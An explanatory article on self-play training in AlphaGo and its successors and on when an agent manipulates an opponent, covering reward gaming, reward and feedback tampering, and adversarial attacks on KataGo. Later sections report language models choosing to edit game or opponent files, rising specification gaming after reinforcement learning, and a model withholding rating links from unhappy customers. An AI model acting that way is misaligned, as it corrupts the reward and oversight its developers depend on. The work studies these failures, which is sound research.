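# Self-play training and the risk that an agent manipulates its opponent

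## How self-play trained AlphaGo and its successors

Self-play trains an agent (a program that chooses actions) by having it play against copies of itself, its past versions or a partner that trains alongside it. Programmers used it for checkers, backgammon and Scrabble long before it became famous through AlphaGo, the DeepMind Go program that beat the top professional Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. According to *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), experts had thought that level of play was at least ten years away.

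In self-play, an agent earns its reward against an opponent that learns from their games. Most machine learning lacks this feature. An image classifier, for example, trains on photographs that stay the same whatever the classifier does. A self-play agent could in principle increase its reward either by getting better at the game or by playing in a way that alters what the opponent learns and makes it easier to beat. How likely the second is depends on who plays whom during training and what each side learns from the games. DeepMind's published procedures for AlphaGo and its successors specify both of these details.

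### Policies, rewards and zero-sum games

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to earn more reward. At each step it sees a state s (in Go, the position on the board), takes an action a (a move) and may receive a numerical reward. The agent's policy is its rule for picking actions. In the programs below, the policy is a neural network that takes a position as input and outputs a probability p(a|s) for each legal move. Training adjusts the network's weights to increase the expected reward.

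In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) gave AlphaGo a reward of zero for every move until the game ended, then +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. They write z for this final result from the perspective of the player to move, so each position in a finished game has z = +1 if the eventual winner was to move and z = −1 if the eventual loser was.

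The simplest way to learn from such a reward is the policy gradient. The agent plays a game to the end and then, for each move, changes its weights ρ in proportion to

z · ∂ log p(a|s) / ∂ρ

The derivative gives the direction in which to change the weights to make that move more likely. Multiplying by z moves the weights in that direction after a win and in the opposite direction after a loss. For example, a policy might give 60% and 40% to the two legal moves in a position. In the simplest case, each move has its own adjustable weight and the step size is 0.1. If the agent plays the first move, a win then raises that move's probability to about 62% and a loss lowers it to about 58%. The rule doesn't identify which moves decided the game, so a blunder in a won game also becomes more likely, and only the average over many games separates good moves from bad ones.

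Go is a zero-sum game, so one player's gain is the other's loss. Such a game has a value, which is the highest average payoff a player can guarantee whatever the opponent does. In rock-paper-scissors the value is 0, and a player secures it by picking each hand at random a third of the time. Against an opponent who always picks rock, a player can earn +1 a round by always picking paper. The value depends only on the rules, but a player's reward also depends on the opponent, and any average reward above the value comes from the opponent's mistakes.

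Go has no dice and no hidden cards, so one could in theory work out the value of any position by recursion. A finished position is worth its result. An unfinished position is worth as much as its best legal move, and each move is worth minus the value of the position it leaves to the opponent. Silver and colleagues call the value of a position s v*(s). Nobody can compute it for Go, because a player has about 250 legal moves per turn and a game lasts about 150 turns. A program can instead estimate vᵖ(s), the average result from s when both sides move according to some policy p. The AlphaGo team would have preferred v*, but used vᵖ with the strongest policy they had.

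### AlphaGo: imitation, then games against earlier versions

AlphaGo's training began with human games. A 13-layer network learned to predict the human's move in 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games on the KGS Go server, played by people the server ranked 6 to 9 dan. On positions outside its training data, the network predicted the move correctly 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier work. This stage involved no opponent or reward, but it gave the later stages a starting point far better than random play.

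In the second stage, the team copied the imitation network's weights into a new policy network and trained it through self-play. In each game, the current network played a past version drawn at random from a pool, and the team added the current weights to the pool every 500 iterations. Each iteration was a batch of 128 games, after which the policy gradient updated only the current network's weights. The past version was a frozen opponent, one whose policy no longer changes. The run lasted 10,000 iterations, or 1.28 million games, with about twenty additions to the pool, and took one day on 50 graphics processors.

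Silver and colleagues trained against a pool of earlier versions, rather than only the latest one, because this "stabilizes training by preventing overfitting to the current policy". Overfitting here means learning tricks that work on one opponent. Suppose the current network misjudges some corner fights. A learner that plays only that network can earn plenty of reward by starting those fights, and its play elsewhere may get worse without reducing its reward. If the learner also has to beat versions from 500 and 5,000 iterations ago, a trick that works on only some of them earns less reward.

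The network produced by this stage won more than 80% of its games against the imitation network. Without lookahead, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, then the strongest open-source Go program, which ran 100,000 simulations per move.

The third stage trained a separate value network to predict the winner from a position. The team first trained it on every position from complete human games. Because successive positions differ by a single stone and share one result, the network memorised results. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. The team then generated 30 million games and kept one position from each. The imitation network opened the game up to a random point, the program made one random legal move, and the reinforcement-learned network played out the rest for both sides. With this data, the error was 0.226 on the training games and 0.234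 on new ones. The value network therefore predicts the average result when AlphaGo's policy network plays itself. If that policy would misplay a position from both sides, the prediction will be wrong no matter how many games the network is trained on.

Self-play contributed to the 2016 AlphaGo mainly through the value network. In matches, AlphaGo combined its networks with a tree search. The network trained to imitate human moves supplied better candidate moves for this search than the stronger network trained by reinforcement learning, "presumably because humans select a diverse beam of promising moves". For the version that beat Lee Sedol, the team trained the value network on fast games played by the whole program, including its search, and repeated the procedure several times. The team later described this as a first step towards the next design, which learned without human games.

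### AlphaGo Zero: learning to match one's own search

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero, which trains without the human games used for AlphaGo. It starts from random weights and is given only the rules. A single network with weights θ takes a position s and outputs the move probabilities p and a prediction v of the result, from −1 to +1.

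To choose a move in training, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search of 1,600 simulations. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows a line of play, always taking the move with the highest Q + U, until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. Q is the average evaluation of the positions that earlier simulations found beyond that move. U is a bonus for exploring,

U(s,a) = k · P(s,a) · √(Σ N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a))

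where P is the network's probability for the move, N(s,a) counts how often the search has tried it, the sum runs over all moves b in that position, and the constant k sets how much to explore. The bonus is large for moves that have a high probability and few visits. At the new position the network gives its evaluation v, and the program averages v into Q for every move along the path.

After the simulations, the program chooses move a with probability π(a), which is proportional to N(a)^(1/τ), where N(a) is the move's visit count and τ is a "temperature". For the first 30 moves τ is 1, so the program picks moves in proportion to their visits and the games vary. After that τ is close to 0, and the program plays the most visited move. The program also mixes random noise into the network's probabilities at the root of the search, so that any move may be tried.

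The search usually picks much stronger moves than the raw network would. That makes π a useful target, and the network trains to reproduce it by reducing the loss

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term measures how far the predicted result v is from the actual result z. The second, the cross-entropy, multiplies each move's search probability by the logarithm of the network's probability and adds up the products. With the minus sign in front, this term is smallest when p equals π. The last term adds a small penalty for large weights to limit overfitting, where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights and c is a constant that the designers set to 0.0001.

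Every 1,000 training steps, the program saves a checkpoint of the network and plays it against the best player so far in a 400-game match. If the checkpoint wins more than 55% of the games, it becomes the best player and generates the next self-play games, 25,000 per iteration. Otherwise, the existing best player keeps generating them. The 55% threshold makes it unlikely that a checkpoint will be promoted by luck, since one that is only as strong as the best player would pass about one test in fifty.

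AlphaGo Zero's first full training run took three days and 4.9 million games of self-play. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. A second run, with a larger network, took 40 days and 29 million games.

### AlphaZero: no best player

In 2018, Silver, Hubert and colleagues extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) under the name AlphaZero, in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*. The loss function is the same, except that z can also be 0, for a draw.

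AlphaZero has no best player and no 400-game test. It keeps one network, training updates that network continually, and every self-play game uses the latest weights. A bad update thus goes straight into the games that supply the next lessons. It seems to have done no lasting harm, since AlphaZero won 61% of its games against AlphaGo Zero, although the designers had changed other things too. (AlphaZero gave up the extra training data that AlphaGo Zero got from rotating and reflecting the board.)

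Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) give fuller counts in an earlier preprint, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. They report 800 simulations per move and 44 million training games in chess, 24 million in shogi and 21 million in Go. The Go games came from a 34-hour run, whereas the run in the 2018 paper lasted 13 days.

### One game, from first move to weight update

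This example follows the published steps of an AlphaGo Zero self-play game, with invented visit counts and an invented result. Black moves first on an empty board. The program runs 1,600 simulations, and suppose three moves receive 800, 480 and 320 visits. The search probabilities are then 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The program picks a move at random using those probabilities, plays it, and stores the position with the probabilities. The same network then plays White by the same steps, with the board presented from White's side. The game continues until both players pass, the search's evaluation drops below a resignation threshold, or the game reaches its limit of 722 moves. Suppose Black wins after 200 moves.

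The program receives no reward until the game ends. It then scores the final board by the rules and uses the result to fill in the missing z for all 200 stored positions. Black won, so z is +1 for the 100 positions where Black was to move and −1 for the 100 where White was. A win by half a point counts as much as a win by a large margin. Both players' moves become training data.

Later, the training process draws 2,048 positions at random from the most recent 500,000 games, including the opening position of this game. The network currently outputs p = (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) for the three moves and v = 0.2. The first term of the loss is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64 and the second is 1.25. The update pushes v up towards 1 and shifts p towards (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the values at which the second term would reach its minimum of 1.03. Many other stored games begin from the same empty board, and White wins some of them,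 so v for that position ends up near the average result.

In AlphaGo's 2016 policy gradient, a result of −1 made the loser's moves less likely. AlphaGo Zero instead trains the network to match the search probabilities for both players' moves, including White's in the lost game. The result z appears only in the term for v, so it affects the choice of moves indirectly. The network learns to give lower evaluations to positions like White's, later searches visit the moves that lead there less often, and the network then learns to match those searches.

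Since one network plays both sides, its rewards in each self-play game average zero, however strong it gets. The training reward cannot show progress, so the team measured progress separately with matches between different checkpoints.

### An opponent that improves with the learner

In self-play, a program can start from random moves and improve because its opponent is about as strong as it is. It wins some games and loses others, so the rewards help it distinguish better moves from worse ones. A beginner who plays only against a master loses every game and can't tell from a reward that is always −1 which moves were less bad. *Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for High-Dimensional Problems, a Survey* (2020) describes self-play as curriculum learning, a sequence of increasingly hard tasks, because the opponent is the agent's environment and plays better as the agent learns.

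After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero went greedily for captures, much as human beginners do. After 19 hours, its games showed the basics of territory, influence and the life and death of groups, and after 70 hours they involved several battles at once. Human beginners learn ladders, which are long capturing sequences, in their first lessons, but the program learned them only much later in its training.

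A curriculum of this kind can also cycle without improving. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that always trains against its latest self moves from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, beating the previous version each time. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes the same problem in larger games, where agents may forget how to play well against their earlier versions. The standard remedy is fictitious self-play, in which the agent trains against a uniform mixture of all its previous policies. AlphaGo's pool is similar but includes only some of the earlier policies.

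How much a learner needs a pool of past opponents seems to depend on the game and the algorithm. AlphaGo Zero had no such pool, yet Silver and colleagues report that it learned smoothly, without the oscillations and forgetting that earlier research had led them to expect. They credit the tree search used during training. Training on the 500,000 most recent games, from about twenty iterations, may also have helped.

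*Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) compares training against current and past selves in a card game with hidden hands. Agents that trained against their current selves scored 43.5% against a scripted player called Smart, and agents that trained against saved past selves scored 40.6%. The paper suggests that a current opponent exposes mistakes the learner still makes, while old opponents reduce the pressure to fix them. The gap is small and comes from one game, and the scripted test opponents might not reveal a weakness that a determined adversary could find. The result is therefore weak evidence against AlphaGo's reason for using a pool of past versions.

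### What the reward depends on

Two properties of these procedures make it possible to ask whether an agent could gain by changing its opponent. The first is that the agent's reward depends on the opponent's policy. Let J(θ, φ) be the average result when an agent with weights θ plays an opponent with weights φ. If φ changes, J can change even if the agent plays exactly as before.

The opponent's weights, φ, come from earlier games. AlphaGo's pool fills with past versions of the learner, each trained on the batches before it. AlphaGo Zero's opponent has learned from previous rounds of self-play, and AlphaZero's opponent learns continually. If θₖ and φₖ are the agent's and opponent's weights in round k, the games between them are used in the update that produces φₖ₊₁, and the agent's reward in the next round is J(θₖ₊₁, φₖ₊₁). The agent's moves in round k therefore help determine both its own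 weights and its opponent's in the next round.

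## What counts as manipulating an opponent

A self-play agent affects its opponent's training whatever it does, so calling every such effect manipulation would make the word useless. A better question is where the agent's extra reward comes from. The source could be better moves, mistakes the opponent already makes, new mistakes the opponent learns from the agent's play, or something outside the game.

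### Four ways to affect an opponent

Ladders in Go can illustrate all four. In a ladder, one player chases a group of stones across the board while the other keeps extending it. If the ladder works, the player extending the group loses all of it. Suppose an agent with weights θ plays a program with weights φ that misreads long ladders.

The agent can raise its average result J(θ, φ) by improving θ, its own play. For example, it can learn to read ladders correctly and chase only when the chase will succeed, which would help it against almost anyone.

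The agent can also exploit a weakness the program already has. If the program handles long ladders badly, the agent can steer the game toward positions where one will arise, even if a good player would punish that choice. The extra reward then comes from a mistake the program was already making before the two met. An adversarial policy, which is trained to beat one particular frozen opponent, works this way.

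The agent can change what the program learns. It lets the program's stones escape from ladders that would have captured them, and loses a few games. If the program trains by AlphaGo's policy gradient, each win makes the moves it played more likely, including running from a ladder. In later games the agent captures the running stones. This requires a co-trained opponent, meaning one that keeps learning from the same games as the agent.

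Finally, the agent can interfere from outside the game, for example by crashing the program or altering the recorded score, so that the result no longer depends on how either side plays ladders.

| Way of affecting the opponent | What changes | What remains after the game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Playing well | The position | Nothing in a frozen opponent; a learning one usually improves |
| Steering it into a weakness | The position, chosen to suit the opponent's errors | A frozen opponent keeps the weakness; a learning one may repair it |
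| Changing what it learns | The opponent's policy | The new habit, until later training removes it |
| Interfering from outside | Files, memory or scoring | A crash ends with the match; an edited file stays edited |

A lasting effect on the opponent is not enough to identify manipulation. A co-trained Go program that keeps losing long ladders will also change, but it will probably learn to stop running. Freezing the opponent so that it can't learn helps distinguish manipulation from ordinary play, because winning a long ladder still helps the agent, while throwing one away only makes it lose games.

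### Bluffs and deliberate losses

A poker bluff can seem like manipulation because it gives an opponent a false belief about the cards. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2019) treats bluffing and slow play (betting low on a strong hand to draw in more money) as results of players modelling each other's reactions. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2026) treats randomised bluffing only as a way to be unpredictable, not as deception.

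Suppose a poker pot holds 2 chips and a player bets 1. The opponent must put in 1 chip for a chance to win 3. If one bet in four is a bluff, calling wins ¼ · 3 − ¾ · 1 = 0 on average, the same as folding, and the opponent would gain nothing from knowing the ratio. A bluff of this kind hides a card for one hand and leaves the opponent's policy alone, so it counts as playing well. By contrast, a player who shows some wild bluffs early in the evening, waits for the others to learn to call, and then bets only on strong hands has changed the others' policies to take advantage of them.

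Ahmadi and colleagues use the pool shark as their example of deception. He plays badly until someone agrees to play for money, then plays well. To measure the gain from deception, they define non-deceptive play as announcing a fixed strategy, possibly a random mix of actions, and sticking to it. The deception bonus is how much more the best sequence of actions earns than the best announced strategy.

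One of the paper's games helps distinguish teaching an opponent from deceiving it. The agent chooses A or B, and the opponent chooses Left or Right. The agent's payoff from A is always 0. Its payoff from B is 1 against Left and 10 against Right (the paper leaves this largest payoff open, and 10 is the value used here). The opponent prefers Right when the agent plays A and Left when the agent plays B. In each round, the opponent picks the action that would have given it the higher total payoff against all the agent's past actions.

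An agent that always plays B earns 1 a round, because the opponent settles on Left. If the agent alternates A and B, it gives up 1 point each time it plays A. But each A tips the opponent's tally towards Right, so the opponent plays Right next and the agent's B earns 10. The agent averages 5 a round, and playing A benefits it only by changing what the opponent learns.

Yet the agent could earn almost as much by announcing its strategy. If it said it would choose at random, playing A slightly more than half the time, the opponent's best reply would be Right and the agent would average just under 5. So the deception bonus here is close to zero, although the agent is clearly shaping the opponent's behaviour. The pool shark's trick, in contrast, stops working once he announces it. Ahmadi and colleagues also construct games in which the bonus grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

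### Which criteria fit a game-playing network

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) is about systems that influence people, such as recommender systems and chatbots. It finds that definitions of manipulation draw on four criteria (incentive, intent, covertness and harm) but doesn't settle on a single definition. Not all four criteria apply easily to a network that plays Go against another network.

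An agent has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour would increase its reward in training. When its opponent is trained alongside it, the agent's moves can affect its later rewards by changing the opponent's weights. Freezing the opponent removes this path. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) analyse diagrams of such paths in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, and point out that the diagrams can rule out an incentive but can't establish one. If no path runs from the agent's actions through the opponent to its reward, the agent can't gain by influencing the opponent, but the presence of a path doesn't guarantee that it can. Even when the agent could gain, training may stop at a policy that never exploits the opportunity.

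Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. Researchers don't agree on how to measure this, and finding a plan inside a Go network would be hard. But one approach that Carroll and colleagues describe needs only behaviour. Researchers check whether a system would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. In self-play, a designer could retrain the agent against an opponent that learns only from other games. If the agent stops misplaying ladders, it was probably misplaying them before because the opponent learned from their games. A definition of manipulation seems to need some condition like this, since otherwise it would include accidents. For example, random noise in AlphaGo Zero's search will sometimes lead it to play a bad move that happens to teach the opponent something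 false.

Carroll and colleagues think that manipulation probably requires covertness, the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Someone who knows about the influence is being persuaded if they agree to it and coerced if they don't. A Go network has no awareness and can't agree to anything. Many learning algorithms produce naive learners, which learn as if the other players were a fixed part of the environment. Any influence on a naive learner is covert in a sense, so the criterion can't distinguish one case from another. Ahmadi and colleagues' benchmark is a usable substitute because it measures how much of the agent's gain would remain after an announcement.

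Deciding whether an agent has harmed its opponent requires a baseline. One definition that Carroll and colleagues discuss says that an action harms someone who would have been better off without it. Every good move in a zero-sum game harms the opponent in that sense, so it makes more sense to look at how well the opponent plays against other players than at how much reward it lost. The baseline is then how well it would have played against them if it had trained with a partner that wasn't steering it. The choice of baseline is contentious for humans, because their preferences change anyway and people disagree about which changes are bad, but playing strength is easier to compare.

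An agent manipulates its opponent if training has led it to choose moves that benefit it through what the opponent learns from them, and if that learning leaves the opponent a worse player than ordinary training would have. Such cases often involve deception, but they don't have to. Opponent shaping is a broader term that covers any choice of actions for their effect on what another agent learns, including effects that help both sides.

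### Is the opponent part of the task or part of the reward?

An agent can also obtain reward that its designer never meant to give. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) distinguishes two ways this can happen. In reward gaming, the agent exploits a reward function that mistakenly gives high reward to behaviour the designer doesn't want. In reward tampering, the agent interferes with the process that computes the reward, including the code, the observations it uses and the place in memory that holds the result. If the reward function is itself a trained model, that process also includes the feedback that trains it. The remedy for gaming is a more accurate reward function, while tampering calls for better protection of the software, hardware and feedback.

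One can argue that an ordinary opponent is part of the task. In Go, the scoring code computes the reward correctly whether the opponent is strong or weak. Agents are supposed to change their environment, which includes the opponent. On this view, deliberately losing ladders to make a training partner play worse is at most reward gaming. The designer wanted a strong player but rewarded wins over one partner, which is only a proxy for strength. It may not even be gaming. If the designer wanted a program that wins as much as possible from learning opponents over a long poker session, then misleading them is part of the task. Leike and colleagues admit that loopholes are difficult to separate from creative solutions, and they give AlphaGo's move 37 as an example of a creative solution. No human would have recommended that move, and it turned the game in AlphaGo's favour.

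A win rate measures an agent's strength only relative to its opponent, so an agent that weakens its training partner corrupts the measurement even though the code is intact. This supports the other side of the argument, but it doesn't seem decisive for an ordinary opponent. The designer can still get a good measurement by testing the agent against independent players, without protecting or repairing the training partner.

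That remedy is not enough when the opponent is also a judge. Leike and colleagues propose recursive reward modelling, in which each agent helps a person to evaluate the next one. They suggest that it might be practical to train the agents jointly, and that they could even be copies of one agent playing different roles in an adversarial game. Suppose one copy writes answers and another looks for flaws in them. The critic is then both an opponent and part of the process that computes the writer's reward. If the writer's answers teach the critic to overlook some kind of flaw, answers with that flaw receive more reward from then on. Everitt and colleagues use the term feedback tampering for cases where an agent influences how its reward function is trained or updated.

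Still, not every case of a judge learning from an agent is tampering. Leike and colleagues recommend updating the reward model during training, because agents learn to exploit one that stays frozen. Everitt and colleagues' definition allows this. A designer assumes that certain conditions will hold under which the implemented reward function will match the intended one, and an agent tampers if it makes those conditions fail. An agent therefore tampers if it trains the critic through a series of answers to let errors through, but not if its answer exposes the critic to a new type of error. However, the definition can be applied only if the designer has stated those conditions.

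In the clear cases, an agent raises its reward by changing what produces the reward instead of doing the intended task better. Reward manipulation is a useful name for this.

### Attacks on the program instead of the player

Interference from outside the game can come through a legal move, which makes it harder to recognise. In 1997, students in an AI class at the University of Texas at Austin entered programs in a contest of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) describes one entry, a neural network produced by artificial evolution, whose output could encode very large coordinates. Networks that opened with an extremely distant move won many games because the other programs enlarged their stored boards to include that square, ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited.

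The move was legal, but it won by crashing the opponents' programs, not by improving the network's position. The opponents didn't learn anything from it, and a restarted program would presumably have played exactly as before and crashed again. This looks like what Leike and colleagues call reward gaming, since the scoring worked as written and counted a forfeit as a win. The network didn't need to plan the crashes either, because evolution keeps networks that win, however they do it.

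Language models can also propose to edit an opponent directly. *Winning at All Cost* (Malmqvist, 2025) described a tic-tac-toe game to o1, o3-mini and r1 and asked each model what it would do next. The model played X in a lost position, with O threatening to complete both diagonals. The available actions included making a move, editing the file that held the board and editing the file that controlled the opponent.

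Without a system prompt, all three models always chose to move. With a system prompt that gave only the aim of winning, o3-mini chose to edit a file in 6% of its responses and the other two never did. With a prompt that described the player as always finding "a creative way to win", the models chose to edit a file in 63% to 81% of responses, depending on the model. Most of these edits changed the board, but 5% to 12% of the responses to this prompt changed the opponent's program.

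Editing that program would permanently replace the opponent's policy, as successful teaching might, but without teaching the opponent anything. So distinguishing outside interference from changing what an opponent learns requires looking at how the change is made as well as what it targets. The experiment is weak evidence about what models tend to do. There was no real game and no file to edit, so it recorded only stated actions, and the prompt with the highest rate of edits came close to asking for them.

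Palisade Research reported in 2025 that language models had tampered with a chess engine. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) cites this as a result from a single toy setting. Its own eight settings include no board games. Every frontier model tested took unintended, high-scoring actions at least some of the time in most of the settings. In four pairs of open models compared before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, the training raised the rate of such actions by 32% to 170%. These results make it harder to dismiss the behaviour as a quirk of one toy game, but they don't show that a model will manipulate an opponent that learns.

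### Failures without a manipulator

Manheim sorts failures between agents into five classes, three of which roughly match the distinctions above. In adversarial optimisation, one agent steers into another's existing weakness by seeking out cases that the other's model handles badly, as when a chess engine picks the openings in which its opponent is weakest. In input spoofing and filtering, an agent puts false evidence into another's training data or hides true evidence from it. In goal co-option, an agent interferes from outside by controlling the computer system that the other agent runs or relies on.

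Deliberately losing ladder games is closest to spoofing, although the games are real and the results count. An agent can also filter its feedback without changing anyone's mind. In one of Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' settings, a customer-service model can send customers a link for rating its work, and the test checks whether it withholds the link more often from angry customers than from satisfied ones.

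The other two classes can occur without a manipulator. Accidental steering occurs when several agents change a system in ways that at least one of them didn't anticipate. Manheim's example is a pair of pricing bots on Amazon that raised the price of an ordinary biology book to tens of millions of dollars. Coordination failure occurs when agents clash even though their goals may be compatible.

Manheim also suspects that self-play is especially prone to another problem, in which a system's mistaken model produces feedback that reinforces the mistake. If two copies of a Go program misjudge the same ladder, neither exploits the other's error, so their games keep reinforcing it even though neither has manipulated the other.

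## Beating a fixed opponent through its blind spots

Against a fixed opponent, an agent can raise its average result only by playing better or by exploiting mistakes the opponent already makes. In some experiments with simulated robots and Go programs, exploiting those mistakes was enough for an agent to beat a strong opponent nearly every time, even though it played badly by any ordinary standard.

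### Robots that win by falling over

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) attacked simulated robots that other researchers had trained to play simple physical games. In You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. Kick and Defend is a penalty shootout, and in Sumo each robot tries to stay upright until the other falls. The robots had trained in pairs through self-play, against randomly chosen old versions of their opponents, for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps.

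The team froze each of these robots, which they call victims, and trained an adversary against it. A frozen victim picks its action from the same probabilities whenever it meets the same situation, so it is effectively part of the environment, and the adversary had an ordinary single-agent learning problem. The adversary had no access to the victim's weights, and its only reward came at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw. Training lasted 20 million time steps, less than 3% of the number used to train the victims, and took about eight hours on four processor cores.

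As the blocker in You Shall Not Pass, the adversary won 86% of its games, compared with 47% for the ordinary blocker trained through self-play. The adversary fell to the ground in a contorted position and never stood up, yet the runner usually failed to reach the line.

The adversary won through what the runner observed, rather than by simply getting in its way. Gleave and colleagues tested this by hiding the adversary from the runner, replacing its position in the runner's observations with a constant typical of where a blocker starts. The blinded runner won 99% of its games against the same adversary. Against the ordinary blocker, blinding the runner raised the blocker's win rate from 47% to 78%.

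Unfamiliar behavior alone probably doesn't explain the adversary's success in You Shall Not Pass and Sumo, where opponents that moved at random or didn't move at all won less than 1% of games. In Kick and Defend, such opponents won 30% to 50% of games, so unfamiliarity alone may explain a good part of the adversary's success there.

The attack was less reliable in Sumo, where a robot that falls over loses at once. The adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but against two others the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games, less than ordinary opponents did. When the robots had four-legged bodies, it won at most 12%. Gleave and colleagues think this is because a four-legged adversary controls fewer of the numbers that the victim observes (15 instead of 24). Another reason may be that a four-legged robot is presumably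 harder to topple.

Gleave and colleagues describe the adversary as manipulating the victim's observations, but the victim, a runner, kept the same policy no matter how many times it lost.

### Training against a frozen KataGo

These robots performed below human level, and stronger training might close such gaps. Wang, Gleave and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023) by attacking KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learns through self-play much as AlphaZero does, and training the network they attacked took the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on one V100 graphics processor.

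Wang and colleagues had their adversary play a frozen KataGo instead of a copy of itself. They trained the adversary only on positions where it was to move, so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. Because the adversary started from random weights and would have lost almost every game to the full-strength program, it first played early KataGo checkpoints. Whenever its win rate passed a threshold, it moved on to a later checkpoint or to one that searched more.

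The adversary also needed a different kind of search. KataGo's search predicts the opponent's replies with KataGo's own network, which makes sense when the opponent is a copy. But a search that assumes good replies will reject a trap that a good reply refutes. Suppose a trap wins the game unless the opponent finds one particular answer, and KataGo plays that answer only 5% of the time. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, a search that assumes the right answer gives the trap a value near −1, even though its value against KataGo is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9.

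Wang and colleagues' adversarial search models KataGo's actual play. Each simulation picks the adversary's moves in the usual way and draws KataGo's moves at random from the probabilities that KataGo's network gives for each position. The attacker therefore has to be able to run KataGo's network on any position, but doesn't need to read its weights. This method predicts KataGo almost perfectly when KataGo plays without search, but underestimates it when it searches. A slower variant runs a full KataGo search at each of KataGo's turns, which multiplies the computation by the size of that search.

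### The passing attack and the scoring rules

The first adversary trained this way won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search, which is about as strong as a top-100 European player. Its training used 0.13% as much compute as KataGo's. The adversary took a small corner for itself, left the rest of the board to KataGo and scattered weak stones through KataGo's area. KataGo then passed, and the adversary passed too, which ended the game.

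Who has won at that point depends on the scoring rules. Human players would normally agree that the scattered stones were dead, remove them and give KataGo the win. Computer Go uses the Tromp-Taylor rules, under which those stones stay on the board. A player scores an empty area only if it borders none of the opponent's stones. The adversary scored its corner, while KataGo got nothing for the empty points around the scattered stones.

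Some Go players thought the win rested on a technicality. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional Level Go AIs* pointed out that KataGo had trained on modified Tromp-Taylor rules that don't require players to capture dead stones in their own territory. Those rules are closer to human practice, so KataGo's readiness to pass might reflect its training. The attackers concede on their website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, that KataGo is right "in a way" to predict a win, since it could easily have captured most of the stones.

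Wang and colleagues reply that they used the modified rules too. The modification removes enemy stones only from areas so secure that their owner could pass on every turn and still keep them, and KataGo passed before its area was that secure. They had also switched off the options that make KataGo pass early as a courtesy to human opponents. The evidence suggests that KataGo made a real mistake under rules it had trained on, but that the mistake was narrow and easy to remove. Wang and colleagues added a hard-coded rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result. The adversary then lost all 1,000 games, and the modified KataGo was about as strong as the original when the two played each other.

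### The cyclic attack

The team then trained a new adversary against the version of KataGo that could no longer pass early. Training it took 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. The new adversary won by capturing stones, so the dispute over dead stones is irrelevant to its wins.

In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The new adversary leads KataGo into building a group that loops around and connects to itself, and then captures the whole loop. In one game that the team's Go expert analysed, the adversary had White and KataGo searched with 1,600 visits per move (a visit is roughly one simulation). White opened poorly, and before move 10 KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at above 90%. From move 20, White built a small group that a good player would consider dead, and KataGo surrounded it. From move 74, White slowly surrounded KataGo's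 surrounding stones. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved its loop with a move that a player with a few months' experience might have found, but it played elsewhere and lost the loop and the game.

KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of such a game, often until one move before the capture. The adversary falls far behind early on, a little like a pool shark losing on purpose, but it recovers within the same game by exploiting a mistake that KataGo makes anyway. KataGo also begins the next game with the same weights, so one game doesn't change how it plays the next.

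The adversary won all 1,048 of its games against KataGo without search. It also won 95.7% of 1,052 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. KataGo still lost 82% of 50 games with a million visits per move, and 72% of 50 games with ten million, which takes over an hour per move on a good home computer. With only 50 games, the true loss rate at ten million visits could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 84%.

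More search helps KataGo, but slowly. The team's expert took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits and found the last position in each where it could still have won. With 500,000 visits, KataGo chose a winning move in eight of the ten. The expert then took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits, and KataGo chose a losing move in all five even with a billion visits. The adversary seems to have adapted to deeper search during training. In a sample of its wins over KataGo with ten million visits, the capture came 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to escape, compared with 6.4 moves for an earlier version trained against shallower search.

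The same adversary loses to beginners. A Go novice on the team beat it twice, by 36.5 and 65.5 points. On the public server KGS, it played more than 2,300 games and was ranked at about 17 kyu, a novice's rank. In these games, its search still used KataGo's network to predict its opponents' replies. This may have put it at a disadvantage against humans, but Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of human play would have helped much.

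KataGo beats human professionals, and the adversary beats KataGo, but the adversary loses to human amateurs. The team therefore had not just found a more efficient way to train a strong Go player.

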